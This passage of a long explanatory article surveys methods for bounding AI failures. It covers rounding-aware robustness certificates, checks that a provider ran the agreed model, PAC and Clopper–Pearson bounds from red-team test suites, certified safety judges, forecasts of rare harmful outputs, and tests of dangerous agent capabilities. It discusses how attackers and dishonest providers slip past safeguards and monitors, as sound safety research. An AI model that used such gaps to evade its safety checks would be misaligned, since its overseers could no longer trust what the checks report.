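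| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 model loses more than half its certificates, while the EMNIST model, which has the same architecture, loses about one percentage point. The difference comes from the task, because E grows with the overall size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Most of the lost certificates may well be true, since the attack found no false ones on the normal CIFAR-10 model. They are lost because a certificate is kept only when there is proof that rounding does no harm.

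The check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes up to about three minutes per model. It rejects every false certificate that Murray found, and it certifies nothing at the usual radii for the models with altered weights. Murray compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding cut the share of images that were correctly classified and certified by ERAN from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the comparison undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. For Murray's check, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52% with measurements.

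The guarantee assumes that the deployed network's arithmetic follows the usual floating-point standard and rounds to the nearest value. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes activations such as tanh that themselves introduce rounding. The theory also doesn't yet cover special low-precision hardware or operations that a GPU merges into one step. The method certifies nothing in half precision. Murray ran the models one operation at a time on a CPU and avoided TensorFlow, a common library, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. He extended the theory, but not the computer-checked proof, to cover that replacement.

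### Checking the program itself

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. Tools for checking ordinary software already model floating-point arithmetic as the computer performs it. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. About one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

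This approach also relies on assumptions. The C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as tanh up to the math library, so a verifier has to assume a particular version. The tools did barely better when given explicit code for these functions. A proof also applies only to the program the tool checked, so a proof for a C program doesn't cover a GPU version of the same network.

### Limits for each operation

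Neither method comes close to handling a large language model. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a rounding error limit for each operation, such as one matrix multiplication, instead of bounding the error of the whole network. It is designed for customers who pay a provider to run a model and want to know that the provider ran the agreed one. They can't compare outputs digit by digit, because an honest provider with a different GPU gets slightly different numbers.

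If a customer or anyone else who repeats the calculation disputes a result, the two sides narrow the disagreement to one operation. They then compare the provider's output for that operation with two limits. One comes from a theoretical analysis of rounding. Yao and colleagues set the other empirically by running each model on several types of GPU with 50 inputs, recording the largest differences, and multiplying them by three. For language models, the empirical limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

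A theoretically correct limit can still leave room for cheating if it is loose. In simulated attacks, a dishonest provider altered many operations at once, keeping every change within its limit. With the most cautious theoretical limits, attacks on the language model BERT-large succeeded up to 58.6% of the time, depending on the target answer. Theoretical limits that hold with at least 99.93% probability reduced BERT-large's rate to zero, but up to 2.4% of attacks on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, still succeeded. No attack succeeded against the empirical limits, and 1,000 honest runs per model caused no false alarms. But the empirical limits are unproven, and rounding error on an unfamiliar GPU or an unusual input could exceed them.

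In normal use, the scheme adds only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, but a dispute requires somebody with comparable hardware to repeat the calculation. Yao and colleagues also assume standard rounding, public weights, and an honest majority on the committee that applies the empirical limits. Unlike a robustness certificate, the scheme can establish that a provider ran the agreed model to within rounding error, but an unsafe model will still pass if the provider runs it honestly.

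## Bounding a failure rate from a sample of tests

Testing a large language model on a sample of cases can put a limit on how often it fails, even though nobody can yet prove that it meets a requirement such as "never gives dangerous instructions". The tester only needs to be able to run the model and grade its outputs. Randomized smoothing already uses this kind of limit for a classifier's votes on one image, and the same statistics work for whole systems.

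The result is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, meaning that the failure rate is at most p with confidence 1 − α. "Approximately" refers to p, and "probably" refers to α, the permitted chance that the bound is wrong.

### When no test fails

If a system fails with probability p on each test, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If its failure rate is higher than p, a clean run is even less likely. So a tester who chooses n such that

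(1 − p)^n ≤ α

and reports "at most p" after a clean run will wrongly report this about a worse system with probability at most α. For p = 1% and α = 5%, the smallest such n is 299, the figure used for the braking controller.

| Permitted failure rate p | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99.9% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
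| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Making p fifty times smaller takes fifty times as many tests, but making α fifty times smaller takes only 2.3 times as many, because n depends on the logarithm of α. Establishing a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and even that rate may be too high for a system that people use billions of times.

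At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no one had a particular side effect, and warns that a count of zero doesn't show that the drug is harmless. The figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. Regulators use it to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

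Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these numbers with the sizes of eight published test suites for language models. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, so a run with no failures on any of them could support a limit of 1%. The largest has 2,100, which is too few for 0.1%. A model that gives harmful output to one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, 59% of the time.

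### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, extends the calculation to samples with failures. If k of n tests fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0 this is the formula for a clean run. With one failure in 299 tests, the limit rises from 1% to 1.58%. To get back to 1%, a tester needs 473 tests with one failure or 628 with two.

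The method can also give a lower limit. An interval with both limits usually allows a chance of error of α/2 at each end, so its upper limit is slightly looser. Getting that limit down to 1% then takes 368 tests without a failure instead of 299. Kaur applies such an interval to a result Anthropic published for its Claude 2 model, which gave flagged responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts that would get a flagged response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

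The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because one failure in 473 tests also supports a 1% bound. A system whose true failure rate is just above 1% would pass under this plan about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that stopping rules that depend on the results need a sequential method. "Anytime-valid" methods let the tester check the results after every test and stop at any point, but their intervals are wider.

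### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% bound describes the method rather than the system, and "safe" here means only that the failure rate is at most p. People often miss both points and read the bound as a 95% chance that the system is safe. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true value over repeated samples. Any particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found the misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

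The difference can be large. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 900 fail in 1.1% of cases and 100 never fail. Each of the 900 has a 3.7% chance of passing all 299 tests, so about 33 of them pass along with the 100 that never fail. About a quarter of the models that pass are then over the 1% limit, although the 95% bound was computed correctly every time. If only 10 of the 1,000 models failed in 1.1% of cases and the rest never failed, fewer than one in a thousand of those that pass would be over the limit.

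To calculate the probability that the system is safe, one therefore has to say how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Kaur shows how much a clean run should change those odds. A clean run on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.5% harm rate against a 1% rate by about 14. But it multiplies the odds of a 0.05% rate against a 0.1% rate by only 1.3, because a clean run was likely at either rate.

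As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses, the 95% confidence level also holds only if every assumption behind the interval is correct. The α accounts only for chance variation in the sample.

### Choosing among many models

The bounds above apply to a single system that the tester chose before seeing the results. Suppose a developer instead tests 20 models, each on its own 299 cases, and deploys one that had no failures. If all 20 have a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one has no failures is 64%.

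The simplest remedy is a *union bound*. The chance that at least one of K bounds is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual chances, so testing each model at α/K keeps the total at α. This takes 597 clean tests per model for 20 models and 986 for 1,000 models. The number of tests grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K.

Training also chooses a model from an enormous number of possible ones, so splitting α equally among them would make a bound computed from the training data useless. Langford (2005) covers the *Occam's razor bound*, which allows unequal shares, as long as they are fixed before anyone sees the data. If a model takes b bits to describe in some agreed code, its share can be α · 2^(−b). For a model with no errors, each extra bit of description then requires another 69 examples at p = 1%. The bound holds for all the possible models at once, so we can certify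 the model with the same data we used to train it.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to a probability distribution over models. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution chosen after training is from one fixed beforehand. If the final distribution puts all its weight on one model, the penalty is again the length of that model's description. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2021) attributes some of the recent interest in these bounds to their success with neural networks.

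### Conformal methods

Conformal methods adjust a rule until it meets a chosen failure rate, rather than measuring the failure rate of a fixed rule. Suppose we have 99 calibration examples, each with a score that is higher for more troublesome cases, and we set a threshold at the 95th lowest score. If the next example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

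Like the marginal guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues, this one holds only on average. Some methods add a separate confidence level. *SAFER* (2025), for example, samples several answers to each question and filters them. It uses Clopper–Pearson limits to keep the share of questions left without an acceptable answer below a chosen level, with a chosen confidence.

### The probability of harmful output to one prompt

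A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt at a given temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The bound accounts only for the randomness of those choices, so a different prompt needs a new bound.

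Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B were tested on four prompts about explosives, hacking and bank robbery, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. None of the sampled responses was harmful, so the lower limits of the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the rate of harmful responses were all zero. The upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, which correspond to samples of about 95 and 11 responses, respectively.

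Nazeri and colleagues then computed better lower limits with a search algorithm. All the possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the model gives the exact probability of every branch. The algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, judging partly by the model's internal activations, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, however poor the search is, so this limit has no α. The lower limits were between about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, except at two settings where the search found no harmful responses.

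For Llama and one of the explosives prompts, at a temperature of 1, the probability of a harmful response is somewhere between 0.00004% and 5.2%, a very wide range. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is right if harmful output must never occur, but a lower limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is compatible with a permitted rate of one in a million. More samples would lower the upper limit, but getting it down to p takes about 3/p responses.

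### Certificates for safety judges

Many developers use a second language model as a judge that blocks or flags harmful outputs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the probability that such a judge is wrong on a randomly drawn prompt and response, provided that both come from the same sources as the certification data.

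They started with five existing judges of up to 8 billion parameters and adapted each to four collections of labelled examples. Because a longer description loosens the bound, they made the adaptations extremely small, and one for an 8-billion-parameter judge fits in 80 bits. The original judge doesn't count toward the description length, since it was fixed before the certification sample was drawn. The table gives results for the most compact type of adaptation at 95% confidence, with the range over the five judges.

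| Dataset | Examples | Error rate on test data | Certified upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the compact judges' bounds are within about two percentage points of the measured error. With LoRA, a standard method of adapting models, the bound was 100% in every case, so it guaranteed nothing. Even the smallest LoRA adaptation took about 0.8 million bits, more than enough to memorise every label in BeaverTails. The compact judges are less accurate, however, with error rates on BeaverTails 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

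Even the best certificate in the table is a weak safety guarantee, because however tight the bound is, it allows the judge to be wrong about one case in six. It also counts false alarms and missed harms together, so if harmful outputs are rare, a judge could miss most of them and still have a low error rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) avoids this by applying a Clopper–Pearson limit to the malicious examples alone, which bounds the share of attacks that the judge misses.

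Lamb and colleagues also compared their PAC-Bayes method with the simpler one of testing on examples held back from training. The simpler method gave tighter bounds on the two small datasets once they held back about 10% of the examples, which is only about 80 for Egida. On Aegis about 1% was enough, and on BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three percentage points of each other. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful if a developer can't spare even that many labelled examples.

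### Tests that resemble one another

These calculations treat the tests as independent draws. Test suites often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so Kaur's 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The limit after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clusters where they matter.

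The unit of counting matters for the same reason. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts in the Claude 2 test (1,640 in total) but reported only how many prompts had a problem. Users receive responses, and the figures don't show what share of responses were harmful. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would also be wrong, since about half the responses to one of the flagged prompts had the problem.

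### Inputs unlike those in the test

Without an assumption that links the test to real use, a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur argues that all the failures might lie in a region that the test almost never samples and users almost always visit, as with the delivery vehicle whose limiter kept it in the braking controller's dip. She also compared two well-known suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the suites are unlike real attacks.

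A guarantee is still possible under a weaker assumption than an exact match between test and use. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the test. For c = 10, keeping the limit at 1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure instead of 299. The tester still has to justify the value of c, which is hard for open-ended conversation. The alternative is to test again whenever conditions change. Lamb and colleagues say that a judge's certificate must be recomputed after any change to the prompts, the monitored model, its system prompt or its sampling settings, but that this takes only one pass over a new labelled sample.

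### Adversaries who choose the inputs

An attacker who knows one failing prompt can use it every time, however rare such prompts are. Including attacks in the test helps only against attacks from the same source. The Egida dataset consists of attempts to get around a model's safety training, so certificates based on it cover further attempts of that kind but not new methods.

A tester can also sample attackers instead of prompts. Kaur warns that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run only one trial. An independent trial starts over with a different operator or random seed and shares nothing with earlier attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such attackers succeed would take 299 independent trials, all of them unsuccessful, and the limit would apply only to attackers with similar skill and resources.

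A few campaigns can be informative if they reliably distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the factor would be only 1.5. Testers can measure these success rates only on models they already know to be acceptable or unsafe, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the rates.

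### Graders who make mistakes

A grader, either a person or a program, has to decide whether each test failed. Nazeri and colleagues used short lists of forbidden words in most of their experiments. One response that counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named a general-purpose networking tool. Missing a real failure is more dangerous for a safety claim than a false alarm like this one. If a grader misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, 299 tests without a flag support an upper limit of only 1.25% on the failure rate, and supporting a limit of 1% takes 373 tests.

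False alarms make the problem harder. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of error when a language model does the grading. If the grader flags a share T of real failures and a share F of acceptable outputs, then a system with failure rate p gets flagged at the rate

F + (T − F) · p.

The tester measures T and F on a small human-labelled set, then compares the flagged rate on a large set with this threshold minus a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates. Feng and colleagues show that this can certify more good models than using the human labels alone, but only if the grader is accurate enough.

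When the failure rate is low, the correction requires many human labels. Suppose T is 80%, F is 5% and the limit is 1%. The grader flags 5% of outputs from a perfect system and 5.75% from a system at the limit, so the tester has to detect a difference of 0.75 percentage points. If people label 1,000 acceptable outputs to estimate F, the standard error in F alone is about 0.69 points, and grading millions more outputs by machine doesn't reduce it.

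People who check a random sample of the machine's grades by hand don't need to trust the grader. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) aimed for human labels on 5% to 15% of the cases. Its method stayed valid when the graders were biased or their errors were strongly correlated, because bad graders only increase the number of human labels it needs. Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. Researchers can correct for this if they know the human error rates and if people and the grader make their mistakes independently.

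### Reusing the test set

A developer who keeps improving a system against the same test set gradually fits the system to it. The cleanest solution is to use fresh cases for the final test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* splits its data into three parts, one for generating candidate prompts for the judge, one for choosing and certifying a prompt, and one for the final evaluation.

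If fresh cases are scarce, limiting the feedback from the test set limits how many extra tests are needed. Suppose the test set returns one yes-or-no answer per round, such as whether the new version beat the old one. After 20 rounds there are about a million possible sequences of answers, so the developer could have ended up with at most that many versions. A union bound over all of them raises the number of clean tests needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 1,678. Each answer adds 69 tests, the same as a bit of description. Giving the developer detailed scores or the failed cases reveals much more, so it requires correspondingly more tests.

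The same problem arises when an AI agent improves itself. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with agents that reuse their benchmarks while they modify themselves. Its method keeps a running lower bound on the agent's total improvement, calculated partly from Clopper–Pearson limits.

### Agents whose steps depend on one another

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the steps of one run are not independent tests. The simplest solution is to count the whole run as one test. The steps can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. However, bounding the failure rate at 1% then takes 299 complete runs, which may be slow and expensive.

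Testing each stage separately takes fewer runs but needs stronger assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analysed a published test of whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could complete a dangerous task with four stages. The models tried each stage ten times from a prepared starting point and failed all 40 times. From these results, they calculated how many attempts an agent could make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row.

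Both figures hold only if the agent's chance of success at a stage never exceeds the chance measured in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. A limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding the key idea for a task, succeeds at every stage if it does, and fails at every stage otherwise. Separate tests of two stages would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the real chance is 10%. Testing the stages separately can't detect this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite evidence that stage-by-stage estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

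Other methods allow some dependence between steps. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including martingale bounds, which allow each step to depend on earlier ones, and versions of conformal prediction for data that are not exchangeable. Nobody has yet extended these methods to agents with runs of varying length and several different safety checks.

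Bensalem and colleagues show how to combine bounds for separate layers of protection without assuming that they fail independently. If a robot is safe whenever three layers all work, and each fails at most 1% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time. The α values add up in the same way, so three bounds at 95% confidence give only 85% confidence that all three are correct. Restoring 95% confidence in all three takes 408 clean tests per layer instead of 299.

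## How small errors grow with use, with time and under optimisation

The small risks from the robot's three safety layers add up to a risk that is still small. But a deployed system may face the same small risk billions of times, or carry an error from each step into the next. Training can also push a system towards the rare cases where a measure of safety is wrong.

### One failure in a million

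Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million and handles a billion requests a day. It will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The probability of at least one failure in N independent requests is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to N·p as long as N·p is well below 1. For p = one in a million:

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
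| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

For minor harms the expected number matters most, and for a catastrophe the chance of even one.

If a chatbot handles a billion requests a day, keeping the chance of any failure in a day down to 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 billion tests without a failure, as many requests as the chatbot handles in 300 days. A deployment of any size needs about 300 times as many failure-free tests as uses to support the same 1% limit.

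### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem in aircraft software. It considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

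Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, but flight controllers receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that rate would be no faster than using them. Chatbot testing doesn't save time this way either, since a test prompt takes about as much computation as a real one.

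Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. Confidence about the next million hours would have to come mostly from prior beliefs, and the evidence for those is usually weak. If a development method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, similar reasoning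 gives only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed in the next.

The requirement is not excessive, because by their figures even one failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Other engineers later cited the paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. They also noted that cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that grades the results can be trusted. For a chatbot, 300 billion clean results would mean little if the grader always missed one type of failure.

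### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Counting failures discards information. A prompt that got a harmless response may have had a one in ten chance of a harmful one, or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a deployment much larger than the test. The method has four steps:

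1. Estimate each test prompt's probability P of producing the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of one particular harmful text.
2. Convert P to the score −log(−log P).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

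For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing harm, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. A developer who had not seen a single harmful response could therefore forecast that the worst of 10,000 prompts has about a 0.2% chance of producing harm, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

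The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values of a large sample tend to follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the one that gives a straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

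In these experiments, deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. A deployment of a billion requests is a million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this would require generating millions to billions of prompts.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The forecasts need each prompt's probability of harm, and estimating a small probability by direct sampling takes many responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful responses. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful response by

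(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the original model's probability of harm. If 100 of 500 responses are harmful and each of those has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones.

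In experiments, the method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 responses per prompt, and the comparison left out prompts for which none of these was harmful, so the agreement doesn't cover the rarest failures. The estimate from a limited sample can be far too low if the unsafe version seldom gives a type of harmful response that the original does give. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

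The same experiments show that testing a single response per prompt can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the same request when other users word it differently.

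### When the forecasts are too low

A forecast can also fail because the test lacks a rare type of prompt. If a type makes up one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 250 has only a 2.5% chance of including it, but a million prompts will include about 100. If the sample misses the rare type, the line fitted to it describes only the common types.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They used it to forecast responses that begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

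These results may differ from the earlier ones because of the prompts. Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate their prompts from instructions about each substance, so the prompts were probably more alike than those from real users.

A better forecasting formula can't make the forecast accurate if the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its behaviour is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the model's behaviour on the deployment set from its behaviour on the test set, and penalise the error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold.

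The test on the toxic prompts used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. The squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. Training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so the method still requires some large-scale testing. It is most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests.

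### Errors that carry over from step to step

So far, each request has been a separate event. When a system acts over time, an error in one step affects the next. Suppose a robot plans its movements with a mathematical model of the world, and a proof shows that in this model it always stays at least 0.05 m outside a forbidden zone. The model's prediction of the robot's position is off by up to 0.02 m per step, and any existing error grows by a factor of 1.1 each step. The largest possible error is then:

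- after one step, 0.02 m
- after two steps, 1.1 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.042 m
- after three steps, 1.1 × 0.042 + 0.02 = 0.066 m

By the third step the error can exceed the margin. The proof is still correct about the model, but it no longer shows that the real robot stays out of the zone. The robot may well stay out, because errors in different directions can cancel.

If the error per step is d and the growth factor is g, the limit after n steps is d·(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1), or n·d when g is 1. With d = 0.02, it depends heavily on g:

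| Growth factor | After 3 steps | After 20 steps | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.035 m | 0.040 m | 0.040 m |
| 0.9 | 0.054 m | 0.176 m | 0.200 m |
| 1.0 | 0.060 m | 0.400 m | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.066 m | 1.15 m | No limit |

Only the first system stays within its margin indefinitely. When errors grow, a more accurate model extends the guarantee surprisingly little. If they grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, reducing the error added at each step from 0.02 m to 0.002 m extends the guarantee from 2 steps to 13, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 24 steps.

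Measuring the robot's real position is more effective. With a measurement every two steps from a sensor that errs by at most 0.005 m, the error never exceeds 1.21 × 0.005 + 0.042 = 0.048 m. A proof that covers two steps can then be applied again after each measurement, so the robot stays safe for as long as the sensor works.

### The dispute over models of the world

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues depends on such a model. A verifier proves that a system meets its safety specification according to a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model will have errors and want the guarantee to reflect them. In their simplest example, the model has at most a small probability of being wrong at each step. If that probability is 0.1%, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.999^50,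 or about 95%, for 50 steps, but only at least about 37% for 1,000 steps.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that any guarantees will apply to rough approximations of the world over short periods. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. On biological risks, he points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the related objection that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

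*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. The model can state a range, such as "the temperature stays below 50 degrees", and a proof that covers the whole range also covers the true value. In the robot example, such a model would include the error of up to 0.02 m per step, and the verifier would not certify the third step. The reply also proposes monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a cautious backup controller when observations depart from the model. The proof then only has to show that the backup can still recover over the next few steps.

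This answers the objection that models are inexact, but somebody still has to establish the range. Engineers can measure it for a robot arm, but the reply's example, a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, has no certified limit on the simulation's error. For people or the human body, a range wide enough to be trustworthy may include so many outcomes that no useful action passes the check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way, with a verifier that covers a set of possible behaviours, so the usefulness of this approach depends heavily on how large that set has to be.

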